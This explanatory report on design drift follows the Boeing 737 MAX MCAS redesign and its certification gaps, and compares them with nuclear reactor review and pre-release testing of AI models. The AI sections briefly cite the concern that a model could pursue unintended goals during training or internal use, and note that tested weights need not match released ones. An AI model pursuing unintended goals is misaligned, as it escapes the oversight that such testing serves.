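# Design drift between early regulator review and the final certified product

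## What is design drift, and why do regulators review unfinished products?

Design drift is the build-up of differences between the version of a product that a regulator or outside tester studied and the version its maker finally sells or deploys. It can happen whenever review begins before the design is finished, which is normal for airliners and nuclear reactors and increasingly common for large AI models.

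The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. On 16 August 2016, officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provisionally ruled that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator sessions before flying the new one. The officials did not know that Boeing had already redesigned MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing admitted this in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

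An early review is any study of a product whose design or training is still under way. The reviewed version is the exact design, description or model that the reviewer studied, and the released version is the product as finally certified, sold or deployed. At an early stage, a regulator often has only documents to study. In May 2012, a month before Boeing formally applied to certify the 737 MAX, the company held a technical briefing with 482 slides. Two lines of text in the slides mentioned MCAS, according to a government inspector's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020), so those lines were the reviewed version of MCAS at that point.

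Reviewers of an unfinished AI model usually get something that works. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step during training. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved at one point in that process. In the main training run, which comes first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour and skills, such as following instructions, refusing some requests and using software tools. A tester who receives a checkpoint partway through post-training can ask it questions and set it tasks just as a customer would. Unlike a set of slides about a planned aircraft, a checkpoint is therefore easy to mistake for the product that customers will get.

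### Why review starts early

Regulators review unfinished products because large projects take years, and a regulator who waited for the finished product would start from nothing at the end. Boeing applied for certification of the first 737 MAX on 30 June 2012 and received it on 8 March 2017, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions and NASA. Reactors can take longer. NuScale, an American company with a design for a small reactor, spent more than eight years in talks with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before applying for approval, and paid $12 million in fees for those talks. World Nuclear News' *NEI issues guidelines for regulatory interactions* attributes these figures to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which was complaining that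 the talks had been less effective than they should have been.

Supporters of early review expect to recover its cost later. Changing a drawing to meet a regulator's objection is easier than changing a finished plant, where a system may have to be rebuilt. The NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers* invites developers to submit short papers on unusual features, such as safety systems that work without pumps or power, so that staff can learn how they work and settle any regulatory problem in time. The final review should also go faster. In the NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a draft that the agency had not adopted as official policy, staff offered a schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one to developers who completed a set list of early steps. One of those steps is submitting a topical report, a document on a single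 technical subject, such as how the fuel behaves in an accident. Staff evaluate the report in advance, and the later application can rely on their findings.

The offer came with the condition that the design "should not change significantly" between the early talks and the application. Staff warned that a substantive change after a topical report could require more review and alter the schedule. The six-month saving therefore depends on keeping the design stable as well as starting early. It is a commitment in a draft rather than a measured result, although the NRC has since written that stakeholders found early talks shortened their reviews.

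Saving time is not the only reason to review AI models early. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a group that tests AI models, argues that a powerful model can do harm before customers use it. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model inside the company, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended while its developers are still training it or using it for their own work. METR therefore asked developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. On this view, testing a checkpoint is useful even if the released model turns out quite different, because the checkpoint is itself a hazard. That difference becomes a problem when someone also uses the result as evidence about the released model.

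### Why designs keep moving

Some drift is the intended result of review. NRIC's *NRC framework for Licensing at INL* (2025), a set of slides for reactor developers, describes assessments in which NRC staff review preliminary design information and send back written observations, which applicants use to improve their applications. Early review achieves little if the developer changes nothing in response, so a rule that froze every design at first review would defeat its purpose.

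Test results also change designs. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 after its test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly when close to a stall at low speed. Competition and customers' wishes had led to MCAS in the first place. According to the facts that Boeing admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company developed the 737 MAX to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. It fitted larger engines to save fuel, the engines changed the aerodynamics, and Boeing added MCAS to counter one effect of that change. Customers' needs also affect reactor designs, since electricity companies buy plants for their output. The NRC first reviewed NuScale's design at 50 megawatts of electricity per module, and NuScale later offered it at a higher power.

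Airlines also wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training, so Boeing made it a design goal that pilots should need none. An early ruling in the company's favour then gave its staff a reason not to report later design changes. In November 2016, when colleagues were considering a change to another part of the flight controls, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX wrote that going back to the regulators with a difference would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. Makers are less willing to report changes that might reopen a provisional ruling when they gain more from it.

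### How evidence about one version can support a claim about another

A reviewer gathers evidence about the reviewed version of a product, A, and concludes that A is safe in some stated respect. This conclusion always rests on assumptions, for example that a function operates only in certain conditions, that a pilot will react within a certain time, or that a test revealed the full extent of a model's abilities. The same evidence supports the same claim about the released version, B, only if each assumption also holds for B or someone rechecks those that may have failed. This reasoning from A to B is called the carry-over argument.

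Boeing claimed that computer-based lessons would be enough to prepare pilots who knew the older aircraft for the 737 MAX. The FAA's training officials provisionally accepted this, partly because they assumed that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew manoeuvre that test pilots fly and airline pilots do not. On the day of the ruling, Boeing's technical pilot described it in an email as a provisional approval, "assuming no significant systems changes to the airplane". By then, Boeing had already redesigned MCAS so that it could activate in other conditions too.

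When an assumption fails, the reason for believing the claim is gone, and only new evidence or a new argument can replace it. The claim may still be true. Version B may be safe, and even safer than A, since makers often change a design to fix something.

Regulators avoid repeating the whole review after every change by asking which assumptions the change affects. The FAA's Changed Product Rule, which governs new versions of aircraft it has already approved, requires a new assessment only of the parts that changed and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for the 737 MAX's flight controls. It found that the rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for the combined effect of many changes, the way systems interact and how pilots respond to them. Calling a part "unaffected" is therefore another assumption,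 and an unreliable one where systems are closely connected. The problem is more extreme for AI models because further training usually adjusts weights throughout the network, so testers cannot identify a part that stayed the same.

The importance of the carry-over argument depends on who learns of a change and what they do about it. Sometimes the reviewer studies the product again after it changes, as the NRC did when NuScale raised its reactor's power. New evidence then covers what changed, and the old evidence has to support only what stayed the same.

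Sometimes a regulator hears that a product has changed but does not reassess it. Telling the regulator about a change is of little use if nobody updates the documents it works from. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA of MCAS's wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had observed the expanded function in test flights. But the international reviewers found that nobody had updated the certification plans, or a preliminary safety assessment, to describe what MCAS now did at low speed.

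A product can also change without the knowledge of the officials who must decide on it. In August 2016, the FAA's training officials did not know about the expansion. Boeing had disclosed it only to airworthiness staff, who worked in a separate part of the agency under different managers. Even there, knowledge of the change was uneven. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that FAA flight-test staff knew of it while key certification engineers said they did not. There is therefore no single answer to whether the FAA knew. A rule requiring another review would address a regulator that knows of a change and does nothing, but officials who were never told need a reliable way to find out.

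A rule about reporting changes doesn't cover a product that stays the same but was described wrongly from the start. A reviewer could discover that problem only by comparing the description with the product. In 2013, three years before the redesign, Boeing employees worried in writing that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an automatic function that the 737 already had, while keeping the name MCAS inside the company. The committee's staff read this as a strategy to escape scrutiny. Boeing replied that the team had eventually decided to keep the name. The staff also conceded that the description was technically accurate and that some papers Boeing gave the FAA did present MCAS as new, so the episode is better evidence of a misleading emphasis than of a false statement.

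### What each kind of review decides

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets its safety rules. US airlines may not operate a new type of aircraft without the FAA's approval. As part of that approval, one group judges whether the aircraft meets airworthiness standards, and another separately sets the minimum training for its pilots. Design drift can make either decision out of date without affecting the other.

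A standard design approval from the NRC's staff can cover a whole reactor design or a major part of one, but it does not allow anyone to build. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), a group that promotes advanced reactors, described its use as "an early, partial licensing determination", with the rest of the plant left to later steps such as a construction permit. Later applicants can cite the approval instead of arguing the same points again. A design certification serves a similar purpose, but it is an NRC rule and binds the agency more tightly. Both are meant to be carried over to plants that nobody has built yet.

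In the United States, a pre-release AI test may not lead to any formal decision. NIST, the national standards institute, announced that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with leading developers that let it evaluate models before public release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on the framework cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the result a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish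 it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) explained that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several AI companies issued that month, is also voluntary.

"Voluntary" may understate the government's influence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, cites two events that followed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Just Security, a legal journal, had argued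 that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system unless a statute authorized it. The two claims are compatible because the administration held back these models through export law and informal requests, without a permit system.

The executive order creates no permit, but for design drift it matters more that the order does not tie the review to a specified design. An aircraft certificate or reactor approval applies to a specified design, so later changes can be compared with it. The order provides for access to a model and for a judgement about whether its cyberattack and defence abilities put it in the covered class. It does not require the developer to release the same weights that the government tested.

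## What changed in the 737 MAX's MCAS after the FAA first studied it?

MCAS could originally move the 737 MAX's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in an unusual manoeuvre, a hard turn at high speed. The version that airlines received could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, worked at low speed as well, and could act repeatedly. Boeing made the main changes in a single redesign in March 2016, a year before certification. The system's reliance on one sensor, which proved critical in both crashes, predated that redesign.

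### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

The 737 sits close to the ground because it dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, clear the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 29 inches on Boeing's 757, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 737 MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward on the wings.

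In their new position, the engines tended to push the 737 MAX's nose up further when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Raising the nose increases this angle and, up to a point, the wing's lift. Beyond that point the wing stalls, which means it loses lift and the aircraft starts to fall. The committee's staff attributed the nose-up push to engine thrust. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, instead describes an aerodynamic effect of the engines and their casings, which Boeing found through testing and analysis. The second explanation is more likely, since the FAA also describes the effect as aerodynamic.

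Pilots felt the effect through the control column, which they pull back to raise the nose. FAA rules require the column to resist firmly enough as an aircraft approaches a stall or turns hard that a pilot cannot easily pull too far. In a wind-up turn, the pilot keeps tightening a turn at high speed, and both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight) rise. Pilots who did this in the 737 MAX felt the column's resistance weaken. Boeing first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings to smooth the handling. When these did not solve the problem, it added MCAS.

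The horizontal tail has two moving parts. The stabiliser is the whole surface, which an electric motor tilts slowly. The elevator is a hinged panel along its rear edge, which the pilot moves with the column. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pushing or pulling. When MCAS tilted the stabiliser's front edge up, the air pushed the tail up and the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to continue the turn, so the column felt as heavy as the rules required.

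MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. In normal use, MCAS undid its own correction by moving the stabiliser back to where it had started, but only once the sensor showed that the angle of attack had fallen again.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing redesigned MCAS in response to its test pilots' findings about low-speed stalls. According to the NTSB, the company wanted to improve the aircraft's behaviour in these stalls and make them easier for a pilot to identify. Engineers presented the plan to the programme's leaders at Everett, Washington, on 30 March. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it.

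An internal email from 1 April 2016 described the purpose of the MCAS change as "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics", but the software now let MCAS act whenever a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the sensor showed a high angle of attack. These conditions could occur during the climb shortly after take-off, when the ground is close and the crew is busy.

The table compares the two designs. Mach numbers express speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.

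| Feature | Early design | Certified design | Changed in 2016? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (largest tail movement in one activation) | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees | Yes |
| Speed range | About Mach 0.6–0.8 | About Mach 0.2–0.8 | Yes |
| G-force condition | MCAS needed a high G-force as well as a high angle of attack | None | Yes |
| Angle-of-attack input | One sensor at a time | One sensor at a time | No |
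| Repeat activation | Only if the G-force condition also held | 5 seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, if the angle reading was still high | Much easier to trigger |

Boeing had engineering reasons for both increasing MCAS's authority and removing the G-force condition. An aircraft slowing towards a stall in roughly level flight experiences a normal G-force, so the old condition would have kept MCAS off just when test pilots wanted it to act. MCAS also needed more authority at low speed because the aerodynamic force on the tail grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the control surface must move about four times as far to have the same effect, and four times the original 0.6 degrees is 2.4, close to the new limit. The new authority was therefore reasonable for a real low-speed stall, but it was dangerous when MCAS acted on an aircraft that was nowhere near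 stalling.

A Boeing requirements sheet from June 2018, which the U.S. House of Representatives published with the record of a hearing, gives the early limit as 0.65 degrees. It equates three seconds of MCAS movement with 0.81 degrees, or 0.27 degrees per second, in tests that used the early limit. The certified version moved the tail at the same rate. If the sheet's rate is right, the tail moved no faster after the redesign, but it kept moving for more than nine seconds instead of a little over two. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* instead reports that the early version moved the tail 0.6 degrees in 10 seconds and the final one 2.5 degrees in the same time, which would mean that the tail also moved faster after the redesign.

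### The single sensor was there before

Every 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. On 17 December 2015, more than three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor or whether the system made some check. The committee's staff treated the email as a warning about the existing single-sensor design.

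AVweb describes the original MCAS as relying on several sensors, including angle-of-attack vanes and accelerometers, which measure G-force. The two accounts agree that the early design needed two kinds of evidence to activate. A broken vane that wrongly showed a high angle would not have activated MCAS in an ordinary climb, because the accelerometers would have shown a normal G-force. Boeing then removed the G-force condition without changing the angle-of-attack arrangement, which made a vane failure much more serious because it could now activate MCAS by itself.

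The sensors' vanes stick out from the aircraft's nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee's staff cite a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. Teal told the staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". His letter to the FAA also identified a more general hazard. Engineers had written software for high-speed turns and then modified it for low-speed flight, and nobody had addressed the consequences.

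### Why a limit on each activation did not limit the total

The limit on how far MCAS could move the tail rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about 4.2 times as far. This limit applied to each activation separately, a flaw the FAA (2020) explained in a summary of its review after the crashes. A pilot could stop or reverse the tail's movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail again by the same amount, regardless of how far it had already moved.

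If a sensor was stuck on a high reading, briefly pressing the trim switches could leave the aircraft worse off than not pressing them, because it would recover a little trim and then trigger another full MCAS activation.

The tail's starting position determines how quickly this could use up its travel. According to *Stabilizer Trim* (2018), an article on the specialist aviation blog Satcom Guru, the stabiliser's nose-down stop is 4.2 degrees from neutral. The cockpit scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up), and each unit is roughly one degree, so the full travel is about 17 degrees. The next table assumes that the pilot touches the switches just long enough to reset MCAS each time and recovers almost none of the lost travel.

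| Distance to the nose-down stop | Activations needed at 0.6 degrees | Activations needed at 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 degrees (tail at neutral) | 7 | 2 |
| 6 degrees (an illustrative setting in flight) | 10 | 3 |
| 17 degrees (full travel) | 29 | 7 |

In the middle case, the tail would reach its stop in a little over half a minute. Partial corrections only delay this. If the pilot recovers 2 degrees after every 2.5-degree activation, each round leaves the tail half a degree further nose-down. After seven rounds it has moved 3.5 degrees nose-down, and the eighth activation brings the total to 6 degrees, where the tail reaches its stop. The pilot can prevent this only by cancelling the whole movement every time or switching off the tail's motor.

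The aircraft becomes uncontrollable before the stabiliser reaches the limit of its travel, because the elevator is much smaller and a badly tilted stabiliser can overpower it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that when Indonesian investigators reproduced the failure in a 737 MAX simulator, they found the column "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

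Pilots also lost a familiar way to stop unwanted tail movement. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling the column back against a nose-down movement operated a switch that cut it off. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that column movement alone had been enough on every Boeing aircraft before the 737 MAX. Slides that Boeing sent to the FAA after a December 2018 meeting confirm that the switch did not stop MCAS, although it still stopped Speed Trim, the older automatic function. The ordinary switch would have interrupted MCAS when a pilot pulled the column back in a tight turn, which is when MCAS had to act, but pilots also pull the column back to fight a false activation.

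Boeing's engineers came close to identifying the problem in June 2016. On a test flight on 13 June, a pilot flying slowly found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim. The engineer who had asked about single-sensor failures saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended a formal investigation. Two days later, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. On 20 June, an engineer did not consider the repeated activations a safety concern, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

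At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing's staff agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, so that it would no longer interfere with that particular test. They concluded that other systems would also react to a false high reading, that MCAS's effect was small in comparison, and that it needed neither a redesign nor further flight tests of the changes. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage repeated activations with well-known piloting techniques. In December 2018, after the first crash, it told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. That is correct if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next begins, but it quickly stops being true if the pilot does not, as the arithmetic above shows.

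### What happened on the two flights

The NTSB described both accidents from flight-recorder data in preliminary reports. The sequences begin in almost the same way.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A workshop had miscalibrated the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor during an earlier repair, and throughout the flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's column began to shake, the standard stall warning. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. MCAS remained inactive until the crew fully retracted the flaps. Then it moved the tail for 10 seconds to push the nose down, about as long as a full activation takes at 0.27 degrees per second.

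The crew trimmed the nose back up. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS activated again, and they corrected it. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

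If all 20 activations had run to their limit, MCAS would have commanded 50 degrees of nose-down movement on a tail with about 17 degrees of travel. The crew's trimming kept the movement from accumulating. The failure could stay hidden because these corrections kept the aircraft flying for most of those six minutes, even though each one allowed MCAS to activate again.

A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then disconnected the tail's electric motor with two cutout switches. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and the crew used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no warning could diagnose the failure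 and handle it with existing procedures. One successful flight is weak support for that conclusion, and the next two crews to face the problem died.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's reading. The captain's column shook, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the tail for nine seconds to push the nose down. The captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. He fully reversed this second movement, but part of the first remained.

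The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that could have easily brought the nose back up. The tail was still set too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim, which means the motor had been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

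On this flight, a few activations were enough to cause a loss of control because the first correction was incomplete and the crew could not easily correct the rest. The Lion Air crew faced many more activations and lost control when their final corrections were too small. In both cases, MCAS did what Boeing had programmed it to do at a high angle of attack. It never returned the tail to its starting position because the faulty sensor kept indicating a high angle.

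### The Air Force's milder version

Boeing had used MCAS before, on the KC-46 Pegasus, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. That version moved the tail once per activation and could not repeat the movement. It had less power to push the nose down and took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column.

The tanker's MCAS shows that Boeing already knew how to build a version that checked a second sensor and yielded to the pilot, although the tanker is a different aircraft and its settings might not have given the 737 MAX the column feel it needed. The early 737 MAX version also had little authority, like the tanker's. The 2016 redesign increased that authority, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA should have treated the 737 MAX's MCAS as a new system.

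### The limits added before the aircraft returned to service

Boeing kept MCAS after the crashes. The FAA found that the 737 MAX would not meet its handling rules without MCAS or something equivalent, and Boeing proposed no substitute. The agency also required tests of the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall, and these showed that it complied with the rules whether MCAS was on or off. This suggests that the aircraft needed MCAS mainly for its handling on the way to a stall, and that losing the function was much less dangerous than having it activate by mistake. It does not prove that the 2016 redesign was unnecessary, because separate rules cover how heavy the column must feel near a stall.

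The new software therefore compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose that figure to allow for normal sensor error and small differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have blocked MCAS on both.

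MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past its threshold. The angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again. If a pilot uses the thumb switches, MCAS pauses and may then finish its movement, but the total movement for each event cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. Using the switches no longer resets MCAS for another activation, as it could under the old rules.

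MCAS now also stops before the stabiliser tilts too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone. This limit addresses the weakness the Indonesian simulator test exposed, and it protects the pilot even if the other checks fail. Each of the aircraft's two flight-control computers now also monitors the commands sent to the stabiliser, so that a fault in one computer, such as a failed chip, cannot move the stabiliser unchecked.

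The FAA (2020) issued an airworthiness directive, effective 20 November 2020, to address the danger that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements. Airlines had to install new software before flying the aircraft again, and their pilots had to complete special training. The FAA also required a test of both angle-of-attack sensors on every aircraft. The largest single MCAS movement remained 2.5 degrees, and in normal conditions MCAS still activates at the same angles of attack.

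## Why did the FAA's review not catch up with the MCAS change?

The FAA approved the 737 MAX's airworthiness and its pilot training separately, and the officials responsible for each decision kept relying on outdated information about MCAS. On the airworthiness side, Boeing tried the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator, decided that a failure would be no more serious than before, and did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The FAA later delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing. On the training side, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and concealed it from the officials who were about to publish the training requirements.

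### How serious Boeing thought a failure would be

Aircraft makers place each possible failure in one of four hazard classes, according to how much harm it could do. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. The table gives the limits the industry generally uses.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
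| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control, less backup equipment or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single fault may cause it |

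The NTSB, which examined parts of Boeing's safety analysis, reported that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Under that rating, one sensor could control MCAS as long as the sensor failed rarely enough. A catastrophic rating would have ruled this out, so engineers would have had to make MCAS compare both sensors or weaken it until a false activation could do little harm.

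Boeing put an MCAS failure outside the normal range of flight in the stricter hazardous class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company met the limit for that class partly by assuming that an aircraft spends only a thousandth of its time in those conditions. If a part fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying that rate by one in a thousand gives 1 in 10 million, so even a fairly unreliable part could pass. The reviewers considered this method non-standard and saw the one-in-a-thousand figure as a guide for choosing test flights.

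A failure's class also depends on whether the crew knows about it. Notes from a May 2014 Boeing meeting, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, list an MCAS failure as minor if the cockpit alerts the crew to it and major if it does not.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing used pilots in a simulator to judge how serious an unwanted MCAS activation would be. Engineers moved the simulated tail at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. After the March 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again and concluded that "major" was still the right hazard class.

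Boeing reconsidered the hazard after changing the design, but its test left out much of what a real crew would face. The engineers moved the tail directly instead of simulating a sensor fault, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stall warning or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB noted that the crews on both accident flights faced these problems at the same time and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

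Boeing's assumptions about pilots were the same for all its models and were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. It expected a pilot to recognise unwanted tail movement easily and counter it with ordinary use of the controls, then quickly trim away any heavy force on the column and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure.

Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond, one to notice the problem and three to react. The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting them. It traced the three-second figure to 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to problems they expected.

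In four seconds, MCAS would move the tail a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily manage. But in November 2012, a Boeing engineer had already emailed two test pilots about a simulator session in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers explained in working papers, which the U.S. House of Representatives later published with the record of a hearing, that the aircraft could not be stopped from exceeding its safe speed.

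Boeing still rated the hazard "major" in a revised 2016 assessment, after it had made MCAS stronger, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The article describes findings by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing kept the rating because it expected pilots to respond within four seconds. It had taken that figure from guidance, but its own test pilot had failed to respond that quickly.

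The redesign also made a slow pilot response more dangerous. The early version of MCAS finished moving the tail before Boeing expected the pilot to act, so a delay let the aircraft dive for longer but did not move the tail any further. With the certified version, the tail moved about 1.1 degrees if the pilot responded after four seconds and 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. Boeing kept its assumption about pilot response time from the early design, although the certified version depended on it more.

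### Why the FAA did not receive a new assessment

Boeing recorded the details of its hazard analysis, including important assumptions, in internal working papers and gave the FAA a summary. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit its revised 2016 hazard assessment to the agency for review or acceptance. An FAA engineer who read only the official submissions would not have seen the 10-second result.

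The formal safety assessment covered only Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS had settings for high speed alone. Boeing added low-speed settings in Revision D, and the certified aircraft used Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS software after Revision C. This finding seems to conflict with the NTSB's account of a second simulator evaluation. The most likely explanation is that Boeing rechecked the hazard class with its pilots but did not redo the formal analysis of the software.

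Boeing left the safety assessment unchanged because it considered high-speed flight the critical case for MCAS. An FAA spokesman similarly said in June 2019 that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. He added that aircraft often need larger control movements at lower speeds.

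That explanation has some engineering basis, but it considers only the force of one activation, leaving out repeated activations and the danger of a dive soon after take-off. It also fits Boeing's reasoning at the time better than the FAA's, because key FAA engineers who should have made the decision later told the inspector general that they had not known about the redesign.

Boeing also missed the problem in another analysis, which covered how combinations of failures would affect the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing considered the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that combination catastrophic but acceptable because it was very unlikely, and it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. Boeing therefore did not separately study false readings from a single sensor, which were far more likely and which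 MCAS had made much more dangerous. Boeing treated this analysis as an internal document too, and the FAA was not required to review it.

The safety documents that Boeing did submit came late. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the FAA received the formal safety assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, within four months of certification. FAA managers told the inspector general that late submission was not unusual. The international reviewers concluded that safety information arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS. For most of the programme, FAA engineers had to rely on briefings and earlier documents, which described the weaker version of MCAS.

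### How the FAA delegated the review

The FAA lets authorised employees of manufacturers make many certification findings on its behalf, as most aviation authorities do. Boeing's authorised organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five airliner families.

Boeing divided the certification work into plans, each setting out how the company would show that a part of the aircraft met the rules. By late 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. MCAS was among the subjects the FAA at first kept for itself. The agency delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal.

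The inspector general found that the FAA engineer who recommended delegating oversight of MCAS had reviewed the safety assessment but did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. An engineer who believed that MCAS could move the tail only slightly had little reason to keep it under the FAA's direct control, so design drift affected the choice of reviewer as well as the review.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant. Boeing had decided that the redesign left the hazard rating at "major". If that judgement was wrong, the same mistake also gave the company a reason not to draw attention to the change.

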